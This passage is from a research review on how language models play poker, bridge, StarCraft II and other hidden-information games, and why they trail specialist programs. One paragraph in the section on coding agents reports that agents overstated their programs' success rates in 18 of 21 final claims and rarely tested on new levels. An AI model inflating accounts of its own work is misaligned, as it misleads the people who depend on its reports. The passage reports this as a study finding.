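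Much of the benefit of code comes from preventing illegal moves. Murphy describes a simpler method in which the language model still plays, but code that it wrote earlier checks each proposed move. Without the checker, 24% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's moves in a text version of Stratego were illegal. With it, all moves were legal in 145 different games, and Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

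Lehrach and colleagues also used the simulators to train small neural networks for ten million steps against an opponent that moved at random. They did this for every game except gin rummy, whose simulator was too inaccurate. The networks beat Gemini at Bargaining and Quadranto and tied with it at Leduc and Hand of War. A language model can thus supply the practice environment for a specialist even if it plays the game badly itself.

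### Simulators that pass their tests and still lose

Random sample games seldom reach the positions that matter between good players. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the risk when the written rules leave something out. The expected harm is

c × (1 − q)ᴺ,

where c is the cost of the missing rule in play, q is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of sample games. In one board game, a tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. Five sample games would miss it 88% of the time, and 100 would miss it 8% of the time. A program without the rule scored 40.4% against a correct one, where an even match gave 49.5%. The language models in the study reliably coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing one from examples.

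The same can happen with the function that guesses hidden information. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon and deliberately wrote a faulty guesser for it. The guesser passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the program using it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault. Because the fault was planted, Beacon shows that such failures are possible but not that language models often produce them.

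### Why searching over guessed cards can mislead

Even if a function that guesses hidden cards passes every test, the search that uses it can still choose bad moves. Suppose a player can take one chip now, or continue and name the colour of a face-down card, winning two chips if right and losing two if wrong. Red and black are equally likely, so continuing gains nothing on average. A program that guesses the card and then searches as if it were face up names the right colour in every simulation, so it values continuing at two chips and always gives up the certain chip. Researchers call this error strategy fusion, because the search combines plans that depend on knowing the card into one that a player who can't see the card could not follow.

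The search that Lehrach and colleagues used avoids the error in this example by pooling the simulations at the point where the player must name a colour. Either answer then averages zero.

Pooling does not help if the program guesses the cards in the wrong proportions. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player has passed with a Queen and now faces a bet. A program that guesses Jack and King equally often calculates an average result of 0 chips for calling and −1 for folding, so it always calls. But when an equilibrium opponent bets, they hold the King three times in four, so calling is no better than folding. Against an opponent who never bluffs, calling loses two chips. The replay test cannot detect this mistake, because both cards are possible. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not guarantee the right probabilities.

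Assuming that every bet means a King would also fail, because the opponent could then bluff with every Jack. The right probabilities depend on both players' strategies, and both CFR and search over public belief states compute the probabilities and strategies together.

### Search algorithms that a language model evolved

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, September 2026) describes a larger experiment. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edited programs, and software tested each edit and kept the promising ones. Part of the code was a general search procedure meant to work across 50 training games. The rest was specific to each game: preferences among moves, estimates of how good a position is, and a function for guessing hidden cards. Each run tried about 6,400 programs and cost roughly $5,400 in model fees.

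The researchers then computed exact exploitability in three small games, with 1,000 simulations per decision for the search programs.

| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard tree search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search procedure | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| The same, with evolved preferences and position values | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
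| The same, with the evolved card-guesser as well | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR after 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The evolved search procedure clearly outperformed standard search in both poker games. In Leduc, it did better with 100 simulations than standard search did with 1,000. But the best evolved program in each game was still 9 to 21 times as exploitable as the strategy from a short run of CFR. In Kuhn poker, even the player who never bluffs with a Jack, with an exploitability of 1/12 (about 0.083), is less exploitable than any search program in the table.

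The comparison with CFR is somewhat unfair to the language model. Low exploitability was not a goal of the evolution, and the framework allowed only variants of tree search, so the model could not have written CFR.

The evolved card-guessers didn't help against a worst-case opponent. They assumed that an opponent's actions reveal something about the opponent's cards. This is often true of ordinary opponents, but a worst-case opponent can exploit the assumption by bluffing. Averaged over all test conditions, the card-guessers slightly increased exploitability in Leduc and Liar's Dice and slightly reduced it in Kuhn poker.

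### Hearts and bridge

Li, Schultz and colleagues also tested the programs from five separate runs against established engines for two larger card games. In Hearts, the programs averaged 38 to 43% against the easiest setting of the Xinxin engine, depending on the number of simulations. Programs from two of the runs beat Xinxin, mainly because they had good rules for avoiding penalty cards. Search had no detectable benefit, since the programs scored only 45 to 51% against versions of themselves without it. The researchers attribute the weaker runs to strategy fusion, which let the simulated opponents coordinate as if they saw the program's hand.

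Search helped more in bridge, where the programs won 60 to 73% of deals against versions that used the same bidding and playing rules without search. But against the engine WBridge5, they won 10 to 16% of deals and lost an average of about 2,000 points per deal, several times the roughly 400 to 600 points earned by bidding and making an ordinary game contract.

Much of the deficit comes from one run, whose program kept bidding up to contracts it could not make and lost more than 5,000 points per deal. With 800 simulations per decision, the other four programs lost about 1,040 points per deal on average, and the best lost 439 and won 37% of deals. Versions that used small trained networks instead of the evolved rules lost about 1,250 to 1,400 points per deal, less than the average of all five runs, but won only 5 to 6% of deals.

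### Poker bots and hand groupings

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (2025), Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write and revise poker bots in five stages, then entered the bots in six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots came first. The better bots generally played a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker ones were more defensive. As on Game Arena, first place does not show how well a bot would do against a specialist program. *CodeClash* (2025), a broader contest for programs written by language models, uses the same poker software.

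These bots play a fixed strategy unless their code adjusts to the opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) prompts a language model to write such code for repeated games of Leduc. The bot receives the outcome of each game and can use it to model its opponent.

A language model can also write just the part of a specialist program that usually requires expert knowledge. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) used a model to decide which poker hands a solver should treat alike. The model reads the rules, proposes several features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one, and scores every hand from 0 to 1 on each feature. A clustering algorithm groups hands with similar scores, and CFR then solves the simplified game.

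The researchers tried this on two late-hand situations released with Libratus. With 100 groups, exploitability was up to 62% lower than when they grouped hands by expected strength alone. The improvement required a leading language model.

Li and Huang invented a betting game called ROVER Trials so that the model could not rely on memorised poker theory. Each player secretly holds a rover with scores for power and grip and one favourite terrain out of five. After the first betting round, the game reveals the terrain, and a rover on its favourite travels ten units further. The bonus adds two units to every rover's average distance, so the average does not show which terrain a rover is good on. The model's groupings beat groupings based on a single number at every level of detail. CFR still did the strategic calculation, so these results show that a language model can help build a specialist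 program but do not show that it can design the whole program.

### Whole programs for StarCraft II and Civilization

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise software on their own, write the entire playing program. Each agent began with a description of the game, a basic interface and an empty file. The instructions included no time limit, although the researchers cut some sessions short. The finished program then played new games without using a language model. StarCraft II and Civilization both hide areas that a player's units cannot see.

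| Opponent built into the game | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, "Elite" | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, "Cheater: Insane" | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, normal, one against one | 4.7% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had won no games at the Elite level, so progress between generations was fast. GPT-6 Astra's results come from only three programs per row, and at the hardest StarCraft II level those programs won 16, 12 and 5 games out of 16 each.

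The agents were less good at judging their own work. In a simpler dungeon game, they overstated a program's success rate in 18 of 21 final claims, and most never tested their program on a new level. One GPT-5.6 agent worked on Civilization for about 190 hours and produced a program that won none of its 16 games. When Huang and Xiao gave Fable 5 new levels for testing in the dungeon game, the success rate of its finished programs was on average 12.4 percentage points higher than when it reused old levels.

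Built-in opponents are a modest standard. The agents' programs did not play against people or against AlphaStar, DeepMind's trained StarCraft II program, which reached Grandmaster level among human players in 2019.

### When the player can build a specialist

GPT-5.3 lost 16 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI when making each decision itself. Someone could instead ask the same model to write a strong poker program, but that program would not be a general language-model agent. Language models could therefore write programs that play nearly as well as the best specialists while still playing much worse themselves.

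So far, the evidence for such a narrow gap is weak. The evolved search programs are far from equilibrium even in Leduc, and their bridge results are poor. The strongest results, in StarCraft II and Civilization, came against the games' built-in opponents. The model's share of the work also varies. Lehrach and colleagues supplied the search algorithm, while Huang and Xiao's agents had to build everything.

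Computing costs do not rule out better programs. The stored strategy for Pluribus cost about $144 to compute, and training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, similar to the model fees for one run of the evolution experiment. The methods behind both are public, so an agent would not have to invent them. Huang and Xiao cite a 2026 study by Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan in which coding agents built a self-play learning program for Connect Four that performed about as well as an outside solver. However, Connect Four has no hidden information, and a program learning poker would also have to randomize its actions with the right probabilities.

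Heads-up hold'em would be a clear test. Researchers could give a coding agent a fixed amount of computation to build a program, then have the program play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI with AIVAT scoring. The program could output its action probabilities with little computation, so researchers could also test it with local best response.

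## Why the margin persists: the explanations tested against the evidence

GPT-5.5 loses about 13 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI when it plays unaided, and about 6 with expert rules in its prompt. Researchers have offered several reasons why language models still trail the specialists. Most describe real weaknesses, but not all of them explain the measured losses, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent and so can't exploit predictable play. Nobody has measured how much a language model would lose in full no-limit hold'em to an opponent that adapts.

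Language models also trail the specialists in Hanabi, where players have nobody to bluff, so a weakness that matters only in bluffing cannot explain the gap there.

### Misread cards

Provost and colleagues think misread cards explain part of the gap, and argue that small mistakes compound during a hand. If misreading were the main cause, a model given a correct description of its situation should play almost as well as a specialist.

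PokerSkill comes close to testing this, because its software labels the hand and the board before the model decides. With those labels, expert advice and a short list of sensible moves, GPT-5.5 still lost 57 mbb/hand, or 43% of what it lost without help. The advice probably produced much of the improvement, so misreading is unlikely to account for all of it. The Hanabi scores are consistent with this, since Ramesh and colleagues found that the models remained well below the trained programs even when software did the bookkeeping.

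Larger models and ordinary code can remove this weakness, and GPT-5.3 already made milder mistakes than GPT-4.

### The right principle at the wrong moment

Li and colleagues think language models have learned poker theory but apply the wrong part of it when the board, the price of calling and the opponent's earlier bets favour different actions. They also say that unaided models make bets that are reasonable individually but inconsistent with one another over a whole hand.

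If they are right, telling a model which consideration matters should help more than giving it extra information. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* found that a rule contrasting two hands halved the models' distance from the solver's strategy, while giving them the solver's raw numbers increased it. PokerSkill's gains also fit this prediction, but they could have other causes.

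In the ToolPoker study by Lin, Dai and colleagues, failure to act on a correct conclusion was rated the smallest of three flaws, which counts against it as an explanation for the margin. Better prompts can reduce the problem, but someone who understands poker has to write them.

### Experiments on randomising

A player who should bluff one time in three has to work out that proportion and then bluff unpredictably at that rate. Several experiments tested only the second step, by telling a model which probabilities to use.

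Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a set probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests for each probability. When told to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Once the requested share passed 50%, they switched to "1". Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to the maximum made almost no difference.

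The same models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o five target distributions. It put an average of 52% of the probability in the wrong place when it gave one answer at a time, compared with 3% when it wrote out all the probabilities in one reply. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

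Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem because the model's internal scores can be too far apart. On some targets, the leading answer was ahead by 14 units on a logarithmic scale, which makes it about a million times as likely as the next. A 70/30 split needs a lead of only ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85, or 16.5, but the highest setting available was 2.

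In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) repeated the test with nine target probabilities from 1% to 99% and six newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. With reasoning on, all six almost always chose the likelier action. A player who always did this, and split evenly when the two probabilities were equal, would miss the targets by 15.4 percentage points on average. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points.

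Letting the models see their earlier choices made their choices patterned instead of random. At a target of 50%, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, compared with about 12 of 48 expected from random sequences. An opponent can exploit such regularity even when the overall proportions are right. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found the same regularity in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Larger models alternated between the two actions, and in some games one player won every round although both had chosen each action half the time.

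### Does a supplied random number help?

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. When the probabilities were prescribed, the models used the tool almost every time, and their errors fell to about what chance alone would produce.

The tool helped less when the models had to choose the probabilities themselves. In Foster's version of matching pennies, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match the column player, who chooses Left or Right. Matching on Top and Left pays the row player *k* times a base prize, matching on Bottom and Right pays twice the base prize, and a mismatch pays the base prize once. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player's two actions earn the same when

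kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/k.

A larger prize for Top should therefore change the column player's behaviour. The row player should still choose Top half the time, because the column player's prizes have not changed. Without the tool, every model with reasoning on favoured Top for its larger prize, choosing it in 95 to 99.7% of replies when *k* = 8. People made the same mistake in the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, choosing Top 96% of the time.

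| Model | Error at set probabilities, no tool | The same, with the tool | How often it drew a number in the game when the prize was large | Error in the game, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | almost always | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% | 12.0 |
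| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

Errors are in percentage points. The share of draws covers *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, but only *k* = 8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Many models worked out the equilibrium but did not follow it. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the right mixture and then argued for a single action, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one". Choosing a single action is not absurd in a one-time game, because either action earns the same against an equilibrium opponent and the prompt did not ask for a random choice.

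An opponent can learn to exploit a model by studying other copies of it. Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best action, then tested that action on the other half. Even with the tool available, the opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than it would at equilibrium against four of the six models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

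A model can also randomise without a tool. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and calculate their choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder. The individual characters are biased, but adding many of them cancels most of the bias. If the characters are independent and the number of options M is prime, the probability in the wrong place is at most

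½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ),

where dᵢ measures how far the *i*th character's remainder is from uniform. With three options and every d equal to 0.25, ten characters are enough to bring this bound below 0.001.

The string method cut GPT-4o's error on a 30/70 choice by 92%. Jang and colleagues had guided the same model through a sampling procedure, which reduced its error only from 52% to 48%. That procedure required the model to produce a random number directly, which it does badly. In 100-game rock-paper-scissors matches against ten programs that look for patterns, the string method kept a model's average score near zero, which is what a truly random player would get.

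Language models can therefore randomise when given a suitable tool or prompt. Their failure to randomise unaided cannot explain why GTO Wizard AI beats them, because that program does not exploit predictable play.

Choosing the right mixture is a harder problem. The models in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* only had to state probabilities, not draw an action, and their answers were still far from the solver's. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of 48 small games with random payoffs, and Llama-3-70B in none. Both are older open-weight models, so newer ones may do better.

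### Judging one hand instead of a range

Provost and colleagues argue that language models look for the best play with the cards they hold and ignore the other hands either player could have. This could cause two problems.

Ignoring one's own range makes a player predictable, which GTO Wizard AI does not punish. Ignoring the opponent's range loses chips directly. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last betting round, and the opponent bets 100 with a range that is one-third bluffs. A hand that beats every bluff but nothing else wins one time in three, so calling breaks even. A hand that beats only half the bluffs wins one time in six, and calling with it loses

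5/6 × 100 − 1/6 × 200 = 50 chips

on average. A player who thinks only "my pair beats a bluff" would call with both hands.

The contrast rules support this explanation, because they make the model compare its hand with another that the solver plays differently. The rules also help when the model has already identified the solver's most frequent action. In those cases, they brought its probabilities 39% closer to the solver's than showing only the hand's path through the decision tree did.

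The evidence from match play is less direct, because the models had no reason to disguise their hands from an equilibrium opponent. A model's written reasoning may also omit considerations that affected its choice. It would be useful to test a model that estimates both players' ranges before every action against GTO Wizard AI, but no published run has done this. GPT-4 lost less in Leduc hold'em when it used the Suspicion-Agent scaffold, which has a similar step, but a Leduc opponent can hold only three kinds of card. Full hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, so a prompt alone may not be enough.

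### Whether longer reasoning replaces search

Specialists such as DeepStack and Libratus search ahead, calculating what could happen next for every hand each player might hold. Language models have no such procedure, and Li and colleagues say this is why PokerSkill sometimes made a series of reasonable bets and then could not call a raise. If written reasoning could replace search, more of it should improve play.

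| Model and measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none or Extra High, result in bb/100 | −57.5 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, High or Extra High, result in bb/100 | −18.2 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.5, low or high, distance from solver | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low or high, distance from solver | 0.235 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.5, low or high, with a contrast rule | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low or high, with a contrast rule | 0.106 | 0.089 |
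| Qwen3.8 27B, off or on, error at set probabilities | 9.1 points | 18.4 points |

The first two rows come from Provost and colleagues, the next four from *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* and the last from Foster.

Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. Raising the reasoning setting from High to Extra High gained GPT-5.3 only 2.2 bb/100, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +12. That interval allows for a useful gain, but not one close to what GPT-5.4 gained from turning reasoning on.

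With more reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved slightly further from the solver's mixture, by 1.9 and 1.2 standard errors. With a contrast rule, both moved slightly closer, by about one standard error or less. The differences are small, but they fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that extra reasoning helps little when a model can't identify which consideration matters.

Reasoning can improve a model's randomness when the task calls for it. Misaki and Akiba had one model produce random numbers from 0 to 127, and the numbers became much more uniform as its reasoning grew longer. But in Foster's tests, models used their reasoning to justify the more likely action.

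Writing is also a slow way to search. DeepStack covers about ten million decision points in under five seconds, and a language model that wrote one word for each would have to write about ten million words. Long practice can also produce strong play without search during the game, as it did for DeepNash, which beat strong Stratego players. An unaided language model has neither search nor long practice, and longer reasoning has so far made up for only part of what it lacks.

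### What the training rewards

Much of a language model's later training rewards answers that software can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Yang and Zhang suspect that this teaches models to give the single most likely answer and avoid varying it. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* argues more broadly that language models learn to predict human writing, while a solver minimises how much an opponent could win. Poker writing mostly explains memorable individual decisions, often ones that exploit a weak player, and seldom gives how often to choose each action across a whole range of hands.

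If later training damages models' ability to choose randomly, that ability should decline as training proceeds. Jang and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage.

| Stage of training | Share of probability in the wrong place |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 23.6% |
| After imitating example answers | 32.1% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 41.1% |
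| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 44.2% |

The error rose at every stage, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers added only 3.1 of the 20.6 points, and most of the increase came before it. Yang and Zhang's explanation is therefore at best incomplete. Mistral 7B also became worse at sampling after training that, according to its public description, used no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

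More training does not in itself make a model worse at sampling. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more words, mostly code, sampled at least as well as the original, while the version trained to follow instructions did far worse. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) also found that models were more random before this kind of training. But the models sampled poorly even before it, failing on two of the five targets that Jang and colleagues used.

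The training argument explains the poker losses less well. Training on checkable problems may even have reduced those losses, since companies use it to teach models to reason, and reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's result.

The argument about human writing has some direct support. An open Qwen model trained on posts from Two Plus Two, a poker forum, picked up vocabulary and rules of thumb but did not reliably learn how to play a range. The contrast-rules paper reports this as a pilot experiment, so it carries less weight than the paper's main results.

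Reinforcement learning can produce good mixed play. Rudolph and colleagues compared policy-gradient methods and found that ordinary algorithms performed well in hidden-information games when they practised against themselves and received an extra reward for randomness. Language models seem to lack practice against an opponent who can exploit their habits. LeAct and DipLLM show that training on a game, with solver or search data, can greatly improve a language model's play. A better prompt does not replace that practice, although experts can write some of what they learned from practice into a prompt.

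### Unequal resources

A contest between a specialist program and a general model is unequal by design. Li and colleagues contrast Libratus, which used 15 million core-hours, with PokerSkill, which needed no game-specific training. If this inequality explains the gap, language models should catch up when given similar resources, but whether they do depends on which resource they are given.

The language models don't lack computing power during play. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost about thirteen times as much as computing Pluribus's stored strategy. Remembering earlier hands is also unlikely to help much against GTO Wizard AI, which doesn't change its play during a match, though it could help more against opponents whose habits can be learned.

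PokerSkill's results show that help from the scaffold improves a model's play. A model with a solver as a tool can play almost as well as the solver, but only because it copies the solver's moves. In Exploding Kittens, however, where neither side had a simulator, the trained agents still easily beat two mid-sized language models.

Practice is the most important difference between the specialist programs and the language models. Trained agents often play millions of games before a test, and even a little training on recorded positions sharply raised a small language model's Hanabi score. This explanation fits poker, Hanabi, Diplomacy and Exploding Kittens, and also accounts for several of the other weaknesses. With enough practice, a player can bluff at the right rate and estimate which hands an opponent is likely to hold without working everything out during play.

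### Is the gap only a lag?

Another view is that language models will overcome all these weaknesses as they improve, without special remedies. Li and colleagues expect poker agents like theirs to get better as the underlying models do, without further engineering. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Provost and colleagues, who report that losses fell from 136 bb/100 for GPT-4 to 16 bb/100 for GPT-5.3 in two years and nine months.

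Language models have also improved quickly at other games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports results from the research group Epoch AI on a single-player card game. Leading models could barely win it a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The game has no human opponent to outguess, and Chen's figures do not compare the models with a specialist program, so they are stronger evidence of rapid progress than of the gap in poker closing.

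The poker results also look less like a steady trend when models with and without reasoning are separated. In 2024, GPT-4o lost more than 60 bb/100. In 2026, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off lost 57.5 bb/100, not a detectable improvement. Nearly all the progress without reasoning therefore came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the rest of the gain came with reasoning. A company can introduce reasoning only once, although it can keep improving it. However, GPT-5.4 may play unusually badly with reasoning off if its developers designed it mainly to reason.

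Scores have changed much less between recent models. GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 16.0, 17.8 and 13.2 bb/100. Claude Opus improved with each release, from −22.3 to −20.4 to −17.0, but the total gain is smaller than its standard error. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same. Progress may have stalled, or it may be continuing too slowly for matches of 5,000 hands to detect.

The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 do little to establish how fast the margin will shrink, since two simple forecasts fit both. If the loss falls in a straight line, it drops by 3.6 bb/100 a month and reaches zero less than five months after GPT-5.3. Beyond that point, the line predicts that language models will win, which is impossible on average against a true equilibrium strategy. If the loss instead shrinks by a constant percentage, it halves about every eleven months and takes another three and a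 half years to fall to 1 bb/100. GPT-5.5's result is consistent with both this slower decline and no progress at all.

A useful forecast would need longer matches and several generations of models, all tested with the same prompt, reasoning setting and version of GTO Wizard AI. At the precision of GPT-5.3's result, each model would need to play about 80,000 hands to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 bb/100 between two models. At GPT-5.3's price of 21 cents a hand, this would cost roughly $17,000 per model. Results for the GPT-6 series would help most, because a year of continued halving should produce a visible change.

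Newer models still have trouble randomising. Without a tool, the models that Foster tested in late 2026 failed in much the same way as those that Yang and Zhang tested a year earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are among their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest ones might do better. But a rising score against GTO Wizard AI would not show whether they randomise better, so any forecast of when language models will match the specialists also needs a measure of exploitability.
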